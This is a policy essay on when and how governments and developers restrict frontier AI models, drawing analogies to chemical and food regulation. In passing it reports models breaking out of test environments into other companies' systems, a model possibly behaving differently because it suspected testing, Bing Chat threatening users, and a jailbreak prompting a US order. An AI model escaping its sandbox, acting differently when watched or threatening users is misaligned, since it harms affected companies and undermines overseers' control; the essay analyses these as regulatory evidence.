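This is the best candidate so far for a regulatory false positive involving an AI model. The claim that the jailbreak gave attackers a dangerous new ability was very probably wrong. But the government never published its reasoning, and it may have relied on a broader claim, that foreigners should not have access to a model with Mythos 5's hacking abilities. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought public reports of those abilities gave this concern a factual basis. Anthropic's disclosure in July that Mythos 5 had broken into real systems would also support it, though the safeguards were off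 at the time. Under Hansen and Tickner's rules, the case would probably count as unsettled.

The legal basis, like the evidence, was unsettled. Mayer Brown called it "without precedent" to require a licence worldwide for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. Anthropic complied with the order but objected that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases, since no company can make a model that resists every jailbreak. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

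After the order, Anthropic began to draft a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The draft has four criteria:

- how much an attacker gains compared with tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack the technique works for
- how little skill and effort it takes to use
- how easily other people could find it.

The Amazon finding would have scored very low on the first criterion, so a shared scale could give governments a more sensible trigger than the mere existence of a jailbreak. But governments would have good reason to want to help write the scale, since the companies would be grading their own failures.

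Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. This less formal method needs no legal basis and is harder for a customer to challenge in court.

### Voluntary rules in Washington

The United States had set up a gentler system ten days before the order. An executive order of 2 June told federal agencies to develop secret tests for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model could then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The programme is voluntary, as Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) explains. Officials could use it to discover a danger before release but not to stop the release, which may be why they turned to export law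 when they thought they had found a danger.

In September the White House followed with an Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. According to Amodei, it recommended placing evaluators inside companies, much as Anthropic had already promised. An evaluator who can see training runs and internal messages would be well placed to notice a warning early, but under a voluntary arrangement the power to act on it stays with the company.

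Amodei wants Congress to go further. His outline for a federal law includes compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. States could impose stricter rules in most areas.

### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the law as a way to avoid both entrenching bad rules early and acting too late. The law is meant to produce the evidence first, by making companies disclose how they manage risks and letting government bodies check those disclosures. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws.

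SB 53 leaves each developer to decide what level of danger would require it to withhold a model, and the state can fine a developer for breaking its own rules. The fines make voluntary promises enforceable, but they can also discourage companies from promising much. They also don't help when a danger falls outside a company's framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, did not require the limited release of Mythos Preview, so if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone, it would have been hard to find a breach of the policy.

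The law therefore contributes to precaution indirectly. By Randall's reasoning, very little evidence is enough to justify it, because its purpose is to produce more evidence. Whether that evidence ever leads to a restriction depends on other laws.

### Recall powers in the European Union

The European Union has the strongest standing powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

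The AI Act, the law that grants these powers, separates the decision to investigate from the decision to restrict. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. An alert restricts nothing by itself, but the Commission can respond by examining the model, and can demand access to do so. This is a sensible use of weak evidence, because a mistaken alert wastes only some staff time, while a company could lose its European business over a mistaken recall.

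The Act sets a vaguer standard of proof for restricting a model than for requesting new safeguards, even though restriction is the more drastic step. The Commission can ask for new safeguards against a systemic risk only after its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model if the measure is necessary and appropriate, although a court would probably expect strong evidence.

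The burden of proof also changes from one stage to the next. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so falls under its stricter duties, if the developer used more than ten trillion trillion calculations to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but has to substantiate the argument. If the Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. But the Commission has to make the case for recalling a model. It can also close a case without a recall by accepting the developer's proposed safeguards and making them binding.

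Nobody yet knows how the Commission will use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, because their models had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could recall a model from the market but would have little control over testing, when the summer's break-ins happened.

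### A British proposal

In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* in November 2026. It calls for developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model, and for a power to stop deployment. The committee can only make recommendations, so neither proposal has legal force unless the government and Parliament adopt it.

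Requiring evidence before release would put the burden of proof on developers, as medicines law does, even if nobody had raised a warning about the particular model. This goes further than Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks in one respect, because a public authority rather than the developer could decide whether the evidence was good enough. How strict the requirement would be depends on the standard of proof. Most models would pass if developers had to show only that they had run competent tests and fixed what they found. But if developers had to rule out every dangerous capability, OpenAI could not have released Astra in August, and Anthropic might not have been able to release Opus 4 the year before.

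### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Trigger | Burden of proof | Restriction | How it ended or could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Weapons threshold not ruled out | Anthropic | Filters and stronger security | Anthropic may relax it if the model proves to be below the threshold |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Small gains close to a biology threshold | OpenAI | Biology safeguards | OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating |
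| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Working attacks on unknown software flaws | No rule applied | Selected partners only | Better safeguards allowed the release of Fable 5 |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | One reported jailbreak | Anthropic, in practice | Ban on foreign users, which became a shutdown | Lifted after 18 days, following retests, a new filter and promises |
| Anthropic's training pauses, summer 2026 | Break-ins during tests | Anthropic | Some tests and training halted | Mostly resumed under new protections |
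| Astra, August 2026 | "Critical" hacking threshold not ruled out | OpenAI | Slower release | In use outside the company by October |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Known hacking and biology capabilities | The applicant | Access by application | Ends for each organisation that Anthropic accepts |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | A higher standard for security and alignment | Anthropic | Pretraining delayed at least six weeks | January, or later if Anthropic extends it |
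| EU AI Act | An evaluation, possibly after an expert alert | Mainly the Commission | New safeguards, limits on sale or recall | The developer can offer binding safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever the company's framework names | Depends on the framework | Whatever the framework requires | Depends on the framework |

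## Do the lessons from chemicals carry over to AI models?

Caffeine is the same substance now as in 1980, so a three-year study could still answer the original question. A frontier model may have several successors in that time. Chemicals and AI models also differ in other ways, some of which favour restricting a model earlier than a regulator would restrict a chemical, while others favour waiting.

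### Safe this year, dangerous next year

OpenAI's GPT-4o failed nearly all the professional hacking exercises it attempted in 2024, but two years later newer models were breaking into real companies' systems. GPT-4o's poor results would have been a bad reason to stop worrying about AI hackers.

A sound finding that a chemical is safe or harmful remains valid, so a food agency can clear a dye once. A finding about a dangerous AI capability usually carries over to later models only if the model has that capability. If a model can find and exploit software flaws, its successor almost certainly can too, because developers rarely try to make a model less capable. But the successor to a model that can't do this might be able to, so whoever clears one model has to assess the next one afresh.

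AI models are replaced quickly, which favours earlier restriction. A warning that is wrong about one model may be right about the next, and a slow study may finish only after its subject is obsolete. However, the same reasoning could justify keeping a restriction forever, since anyone whose warning fails can say it will come true with the next model. People did eventually use language models for covert propaganda, as OpenAI had feared in 2019, but that would have been a poor reason to withhold GPT-2 for years. When a warning about one model fails, the restriction on that model should end, and testers should check its successor afresh.

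A warning about how a model tends to behave is less likely to carry over to its successor. In AISI's simulated exercises, for example, the successor to Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far less often, though it may have suspected it was being tested.

### What a developer can take back

People can usually stop using a chemical, even if some of it stays in their bodies. A closed model, which runs only on its developer's systems, is even easier to stop. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer at once, whereas a soft-drink company would have to collect its cans from the shops. This is a reason to restrict closed models later, as long as the developer watches for misuse and is willing to act on what it finds. Switching off a model doesn't prevent harm that happens before anyone notices, or after a thief has copied the model.

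Once an open-weight model is released, no one can recall the copies. A comparable food dye would be one that anyone could copy at home for free. Any restriction has to come before the release, when the evidence is likely to be weakest, so it makes sense to require less evidence for restricting these models.

At least one open-weight developer has taken a precaution of this kind. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI measured how well its new model could write working attacks on software, then reduced that ability before publishing the weights. The released model was still close to the frontier at most other things. The precaution may not last, because anyone with the weights can try to train the ability back in.

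It is already too late to restrict many specialised biology models. According to the think tank BISI's summary (2026) of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23 percent of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those are fully open-source. Only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

A model can also do harm before its release. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, just as cadmium injured the factory workers who made batteries rather than the people who bought them. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. A rule that applies only when a company sells a model would come too late to prevent such harm, which is another reason to restrict early, during training and testing.

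### How soon rivals catch up

Shoppers who worried about caffeine in the 1980s could switch to caffeine-free cola, which could not cause the harm they feared. But someone who loses access to an AI model will look for another with the same abilities, which may have the same dangers and weaker safeguards. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

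How much a restriction achieves therefore depends on how far behind the alternatives are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on an index of general ability. By this measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

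The gap in cybersecurity seems to be larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, put it at six to seven months in October. Earlier in the year, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap about twice as large on eight private tests as on nine public ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because models may have memorised answers to the public ones.

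| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public tests | 4–6 months |
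| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private tests | 8–10 months |

All these figures start from models that outsiders could test. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

If a rival will catch up soon, that is a reason for a shorter restriction. In the hospital example, restricting the model for a year would lose 1 if the model was safe and avoid a net loss of 9 if it was dangerous, so the threshold for restricting it was a 10 percent chance of danger. Suppose an equally capable open-weight model will appear after six months, and that this halves the loss avoided to 4.5. The threshold for a one-year restriction rises to 1/5.5, or 18 percent. The chance of danger after the first test is 17 percent, just below that threshold, so the developer should not restrict the model for a year. But a six-month restriction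 would lose only 0.5 and still avoid about 4.5, so its threshold is again 10 percent.

Even a short restriction may achieve nothing if a rival has already caught up. The American order against Fable 5 had this weakness, since other public models could find the same software flaws. Governments therefore have reason to write rules that cover every developer with a comparable model, and to wait when they can restrict only one of them.

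In June 2026, Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* went further. It agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that organisations should prepare because governments can no longer keep powerful AI hacking tools away from malicious people. That is probably true in the long run, but a six-month delay is useful if software makers use it to fix flaws. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

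Preparing also has risks. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. The extra time helps only if fixes reach users before attackers can use them to build attacks.

### Uses that a restriction delays

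The battery factory's ventilation removed cadmium dust, which was of no use to anyone. A capable AI model is more like the nitrites in bacon, which did good as well as harm, so restricting it can also take away benefits. The American order, for example, also stopped security specialists from using Mythos 5 to fix flaws.

This favours later or milder restrictions. Giving a hacking model only to vetted defenders is a compromise, like limiting nitrites instead of banning them. This compromise still delays some good uses, because a small hospital may not know how to apply for access or may have no one to run the model.

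How much people lose when a model is withheld depends on what else is slowing them down. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the pace of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. If this is right, withholding a model from drug researchers for six weeks would hardly delay a cure. A six-week gap in security work could do more damage, since programmers can sometimes write and release a fix in days.

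### Who has the evidence

Outsiders studying a closed AI model depend on its developer for access, and usually can't see its training or the records of its internal use. Collins, by contrast, could buy caffeine and rats without a soft-drink company's help. Chemical companies also held important evidence, such as the American recovery plant's measurements of cadmium in the air, but a scientist who distrusted those measurements could still test cadmium on rats.

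*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. The law can even encourage companies to avoid learning about dangers. The paper quotes legal advice warning companies that a written record of a danger can hurt them in court, so an engineer who emails a manager about a flaw may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit.

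The best way for outside researchers to find out whether a safeguard works is to try to break it. Developers' terms of service usually forbid this, so researchers who try may lose access or be sued.

All this favours requiring developers to produce evidence before anyone has a specific suspicion. It is a weaker argument for restricting models early. A company that reports nothing may be hiding something, may have found nothing or may not have looked, and a duty to test and report would help the public tell which.

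### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls the policymaker's problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems are gaining abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society vulnerable to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

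The first half of the dilemma includes useless remedies as well as false alarms, since a government can be right about a danger and still choose a measure that doesn't reduce it. With cadmium, officials could be confident that less dust in the air meant less cadmium in workers' lungs. They can be much less confident that a filter on an AI model will stop a determined attacker, or that a rule about one company's models will reduce attacks at all when other models are available. This uncertainty favours waiting, or choosing measures that are easy to undo.

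But some measures also produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will improve that understanding and usually costs little.

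Their list of 15 such measures includes registering frontier models, commissioning independent risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine as of February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. Several American states have since passed disclosure laws.

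### A duty to act without proof

Two arguments support making developers or governments act before harm is proved, and one of them is legal. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. It treats the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law and combines it with the right to life, which can require a state to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. If this is correct, governments can't excuse inaction by citing disagreement among experts, and campaigners don't have to wait for a new treaty.

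The argument has limits. The paper acknowledges that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle, and that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely. Most early warnings about models also concern lesser harms, such as a break-in at a company. A government with a duty to regulate might meet it by requiring good tests rather than by restricting a model until its developer shows that it is safe.

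Casper and colleagues make the other argument, that a government that acts only on existing evidence will neglect some dangers for reasons unrelated to their size. Researchers can measure a model's exam scores more easily than its slow effects on society, and much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect. An unprecedented disaster also has no earlier cases to study. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before the one that killed its crew.

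They also cite a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Companies used similar arguments to delay action on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

Like the European Environment Agency's first set of case studies, these comparisons are flawed because they include only dangers that were real. The soft-drink industry also disputed the early evidence against caffeine, and it was largely right about birth defects. A company's demand for more research is therefore poor evidence about whether its product is dangerous. It is more informative to see whether the company pays for the research, publishes the results and lets others check them.

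### Waiting for better evidence

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues object that five of the group had undisclosed ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. Readers should know about those ties, but as with the industry's caffeine research, they don't make the argument wrong.

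The position is also less passive than its critics sometimes suggest. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues proposed that governments encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm afterwards and protect outside researchers. Casper and colleagues want much the same. The disagreement is mainly about emphasis, with Bommasani's group more worried about restrictions without evidence and Casper's about the lack of evidence becoming an excuse not to act.

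Bommasani's group emphasises marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as a search engine. The first exercises on AI and biological weapons raised alarm without comparing models with existing tools, and so did the jailbreak report behind the American order.

Small improvements add up, as OpenAI argued about ChatGPT agent, so marginal risk can mislead a regulator who compares each new model only with those already on sale. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would show the accumulated change. The regulator needs the fixed baseline to measure the danger, and also needs the comparison with existing models to judge whether restricting this particular model would reduce it.

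### Preparing instead of restricting

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour several kinds of defence and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. A hospital that keeps its software updated and can restore its records after an attack is safer whichever model the attacker used, or if the attacker used no AI at all. Money spent on these defences is therefore not wasted if the warning about a particular model proves false, an advantage few restrictions have.

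Resilience works best against harms that people can repair. A hospital can restore its records, but it can't bring back patients who died while the computers were down. Some defences also take much longer to build than the few months by which open-weight models lag behind frontier models. To respond to a new pathogen, for example, society might need vaccines, factories and trained staff.

The two approaches can support each other. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview combined the two by withholding the model from the public while selected partners used it to strengthen their software. That restriction became harder to justify as the partners finished the work, which would not be true of one imposed only to keep a dangerous tool off the market.

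### Limits on the government

The libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, and that this endangers speech the US Constitution protects. This concern hardly arises with cadmium, but people use language models to write, find information and argue about politics. An official who can switch off a model on weak evidence could do so because of what it writes about that official.

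The order against Fable 5 illustrates the problem, even if nobody had such a motive, because the government published neither its reasons nor its standard of proof. A weak trigger makes this power easier to abuse, because almost any model will produce an alarming result in some test. This difference is therefore a reason to restrict later, or at least to publish the trigger and let a court review the decision. The objection is weaker when a developer restricts its own model.

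Critics of this kind object most strongly to broad bans. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacks a bill that, in its description, would bring AI and advanced computing under comprehensive government control. Huddleston (2026), in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, argues that policies that prevent the development of competitive open-source models in the United States would harm the country's AI industry. The best open-weight model is Chinese, so an American rule against releasing weights would not remove such models from the internet. It could still prevent a release that would make a new danger available to everyone several months sooner.

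### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much freedom to give up for safety. Others are about facts, and evidence already exists on some of those.

One factual question is whether AI is advancing as fast as the warnings assume. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up on well-specified tasks. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. Both findings can be true. Hacking is easy to check because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, so a warning about it can be correct even if AI remains poor at open-ended research. A forecast that AI will soon run its own research depends much more on progress in open-ended work.

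People also disagree about whether companies will reveal dangers voluntarily. Microsoft's silence about Bing Chat suggests they won't. OpenAI and Anthropic did disclose the break-ins of 2026, which is evidence of openness, though only from the incidents we know about. Anthropic's redactions to METR's evidence are a reason not to rely on goodwill alone.

The dispute about resilience depends partly on whether defenders use a delay well. The Firefox result is discouraging, but it concerns the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it, which software makers can shorten. A better test would be to count how many of the flaws that Mythos Preview's partners found were fixed on users' machines before open-weight models could exploit them.

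There is much less evidence about how well governments choose which AI models to restrict. Hansen and Tickner confirmed few cases of needless regulation, but agencies had usually spent years on those decisions and could consult scientists outside the companies concerned. The main example for publicly available frontier models is the order against Fable 5, and one case is not enough to judge from.

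## How can a restriction be made to end when the warning fails?

The US government never published what evidence would end its order against Fable 5. Without such a statement, officials can always ask for another test, no matter how many the developer has passed.

### Warnings that a test can refute

Suppose an evaluator warns that a model could help amateurs make a biological weapon. No experiment can refute the warning, because it is true if any way of using the model would work. If 100 amateurs try and fail, that shows only that these testers did not find the ability with this much elicitation. Better prompts or more patience might have succeeded.

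The evaluator can solve this by making a narrower claim before the test begins. The claim should name the model, the task, the comparison group, the size of the effect and the number of independent trials. For example, the evaluator might claim that novices using this version of the model with its filters off will complete a certain laboratory task at least twice as often as novices using only the internet. If a large enough trial finds no such difference, the claim has failed. A claim about experts might still be true, but somebody would have to make and test it separately.

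The trial's required size depends on how many people can do the task without a model. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 6.6 percent of the volunteers without a model completed the central tasks. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as that trial had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from that level. If 30 percent could do the task unaided, about 40 in each group would be enough. This gives evaluators a good reason to choose an easier task, but they then have to argue that success at it predicts success at the dangerous one.

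Trials are cheaper when the model works alone. If it fails in all of n independent attempts, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true success rate is below about 3/n. Thirty failures lower that limit to 10 percent, and 300 lower it to 1 percent. Even 1 percent may be too high, since at that rate a criminal who could attack 1,000 companies would expect to break into ten. The attempts also have to be independent. If testers run the model 300 times on one practice network, a single fault in that network can spoil every result.

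The claim should also specify how much computing time the model gets, because models often do better with more. Before testing the suspect model, evaluators can try their method on another model known to have the ability. If the method fails to find the ability there, failing to find it in the suspect model is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### What the law requires of a provisional measure

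Rulings under the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health explain in some detail what a government must do to keep a restriction that it based on weak evidence. The agreement does not cover AI models.

Governments must normally base such restrictions on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 lets them act provisionally when they lack the evidence for an adequate one, as long as they rely on the relevant information they do have. To keep a provisional measure, they must look for the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, explained these conditions in a 2008 report.

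The government should be able to name the gaps in the evidence and the steps it will take to fill them, though it need not guarantee results. How much time is reasonable depends partly on how hard the information is to get. The Appellate Body also noted that scientists can always do more research, which does not by itself make the existing evidence insufficient. An AI regulator bound by the same rule couldn't keep a model restricted merely because another test was possible.

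New findings sometimes call a settled scientific answer into question. A WTO panel had required a "critical mass" of new evidence before a government could act provisionally in that situation. The Appellate Body thought this too strict, because it could be read as requiring a scientific revolution. Under its test, credible new evidence has to cast doubt on whether the old evidence still allows an objective assessment. Applied to AI, this would let an authority restrict a model again after clearing it if someone found a much better way of drawing out its abilities, but not if the model only scored slightly better on an old test.

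The European Commission adopted similar conditions in its 2000 communication, but its version makes restrictions easier to keep. A precautionary measure stays in place as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society. The Commission ties the end of a measure to progress in science rather than to a date, and adds that tight budgets or other political priorities do not excuse long delays. This is reasonable because studies rarely finish on schedule, but it also means that a measure never has to end if no study settles the question.

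Reviews don't help much if nobody has decided what reviewers should look for. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, examined eight EU laws and several court judgments and regulatory decisions. Some of the laws required a review when new evidence appeared, but none gave guidance on what information would justify re-examining the risk. Without that guidance, officials could hold each review on time and still keep renewing the restriction.

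### The ban on hormone-treated beef

In the 1970s, Europeans learned that French farmers had illegally given veal calves a synthetic hormone, and many linked the hormone to reports of hormonal irregularities in Italian adolescents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017), what is now the EU began restricting hormones in livestock in 1981. From 1989 it barred imports of meat from cattle given any of six growth hormones. American farmers use such hormones on about two-thirds of their cattle, because treated animals grow faster on less feed.

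The United States challenged the ban, and a WTO panel ruled against it in 1997, partly because the EU had not based it on a risk assessment. The Appellate Body agreed in 1998 but left the EU free to carry out such an assessment. The EU missed its May 1999 deadline, and that July the United States put duties of 100 percent on selected European goods.

The EU paid for 17 studies and changed the ban in 2003. It permanently banned one hormone, oestradiol-17β, which its scientists considered carcinogenic. It banned the other five provisionally because it decided that the evidence was too limited to estimate the risk. The directive, as published on EU Monitor, a website about EU legislation, keeps the provisional ban in place while the EU seeks more complete information.

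In 2007 the European Food Safety Authority reviewed the newer research. It found convincing evidence that people who eat more red meat get certain cancers more often, but did not know whether hormone residues contribute. The new data did not help it estimate the risk, so it saw no need to revise the earlier assessments, and the ban stayed in place.

A WTO panel ruled against the new version of the ban in March 2008, and the Appellate Body reversed that ruling in October. Böckenförde's *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again* (2008) explains that the Appellate Body found that the panel had put the burden of proof on the wrong side and had wrongly redone the scientific assessment itself. Because the Appellate Body did not have enough facts to decide whether the ban was legal, it left both the ban and the American duties in place. It told the parties to start new proceedings, and all of them declared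 victory. The Congressional Research Service describes the reversal less precisely, as a finding that the ban was compatible with WTO law.

Under a 2009 compromise, the EU admitted more beef from cattle raised without the hormones, and the United States suspended its duties. The provisional ban was more than 13 years old when the Congressional Research Service updated its history in January 2017. *Hormones in Meat*, a page from the Food Safety Authority of Ireland, still lists the prohibition.

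The ban may have been justified, and it has not been proven a false alarm. The United States cites many reviews, including some by British and international committees, that found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly. EU scientists disagreed, and the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* counts the ban as one of only five examples of precautionary action in 34 case studies.

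But the history shows how a provisional measure can last for decades even when a government pays for research. EU scientists concluded that they could not define a safe threshold for any of the six hormones. Without a threshold, no measurement of residues in meat, however low, can show that they are below a safe level. More residue studies could therefore add information without ever meeting a condition for lifting the ban.

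### Why restrictions outlive their evidence

An official who lifts a restriction too early may have to explain the decision to an inquiry after people are hurt, but seldom has to explain keeping a needless one. Keeping the restriction is therefore safer for the official's career, whatever the evidence. Restrictions can still be ended. When the US government dropped its saccharin label, the explanation of the rat tumours gave officials a good answer to anyone who blamed them.

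Often nobody has a reason to pay for research that would show whether a warning was right. The European Environment Agency reports that only about 3 percent of a €28.5 billion EU research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology went to investigating hazards. Companies may pay for such research if a restriction threatens a product they expect to sell for decades, as soft-drink makers did with caffeine, but few AI models last that long.

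Independent researchers may want to do the work but be unable to get the product. In the United States, 26 academics complained that companies' control over genetically modified seeds was obstructing their research. Access to seeds has since improved somewhat, but researchers who want to test a closed AI model have the same problem.

Restrictions also benefit some businesses. Many European cattle farmers supported the hormone ban partly because it kept out cheaper American beef. If a government restricts one AI company's best model, the company's competitors gain customers and have a reason to argue for extending the restriction.

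People who want to keep a restriction can also change the argument for it. The EU defended its hormone ban by citing consumers' worries, animal welfare, the quality of the meat and the effects on its beef and milk industries, as well as human health. Any of these might be a good reason for a ban, but cancer research can't settle them. Sometimes the other harm is real and enough to justify a restriction, as the kidney damage from cadmium was. A fair rule would let an authority act on a new concern only if the evidence for it met the trigger on its own. The authority would then start a separate restriction with its own lifting condition.

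### Why restrictions end too soon

Commercial pressure works in the opposite direction. Some senior public health scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925. According to the European Environment Agency, the industry had a near-monopoly on research into it for roughly the next half-century, so regulators depended on evidence from the companies they were supposed to regulate. Bourguignon notes that scientists have since associated high lead exposure with brain damage in children.

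In nearly all of the European Environment Agency's case studies, companies expected to profit from continuing to sell or use the suspect product, largely because other people would suffer most of the damage. A developer with a restricted model has the same incentive to push for its release.

Governments also face pressure to lift restrictions. The American duties made the hormone ban more expensive to keep, but they were not evidence about whether the hormones were safe. A government might similarly lift a restriction on an AI model to settle a trade dispute, or because a foreign rival had published an equally capable one. The rival's release could be a good reason, but officials should state that reason instead of announcing that the model is safe.

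Uncertainty helps whoever does not bear the burden of proof. If a restriction ends when the evidence is inconclusive, the restricted company gains from confusing the research, a strategy the European Environment Agency documents for tobacco, lead and asbestos. If the restriction stays in place instead, the company's competitors gain from the same confusion. The conditions for lifting a restriction should therefore specify what happens after an unclear result, as well as after a positive or negative one.

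### Remedies and their weaknesses

The simplest remedy is an expiry date. If a restriction ends after 90 days unless the authority renews it, officials who want to keep it have to act and give reasons. This returns the burden of proof from the developer to the authority. But the evidence may not be ready in time. A developer could cause the delay by handing over its model late, so days lost in this way should not count towards the 90. Officials could also renew the restriction out of habit, unless the rules require new evidence for each renewal.

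It is reasonable to charge the developer for the retest, since it will profit if the model passes. But an evaluator that depends on developers for work may not want to disappoint them. The authority can reduce this problem by collecting the fee, choosing the evaluator itself and publishing every result. It would still need to help small developers, because a fee that OpenAI would hardly notice could stop a university from releasing a model.

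The European Environment Agency also favours assurance bonds, which are deposits that a company forfeits if its product does harm. A bond would give a developer a reason not to press for an early release, but no company could deposit enough to cover a catastrophe.

An authority can also widen access in stages, starting with vetted customers. Each stage restores some of the model's benefits and produces evidence from real use. But vetted customers are a poor sample of the people who cause concern. If 500 hospitals use a model for three months without misusing it, we learn very little about what criminals would do. A middle stage may also last too long, because the most influential customers stop complaining once they have access.

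Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so it should require stronger evidence than selling access does. Evaluators could test what the model can do after experts have removed its safeguards and retrained it for the harmful task. The risk is that no model would ever pass, which would hurt researchers and small companies that rely on open-weight models. Evaluators can reduce this risk by comparing the new model with those that anyone can already download.

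A right of appeal lets somebody outside the authority check its reasoning. Garnett and Parsons looked at seven EU regulatory decisions and court judgments. Authorities or judges rejected product bans in four cases and upheld them in two. A challenge can therefore succeed, but we can't estimate how often from these cases, because Garnett and Parsons chose them to illustrate different issues.

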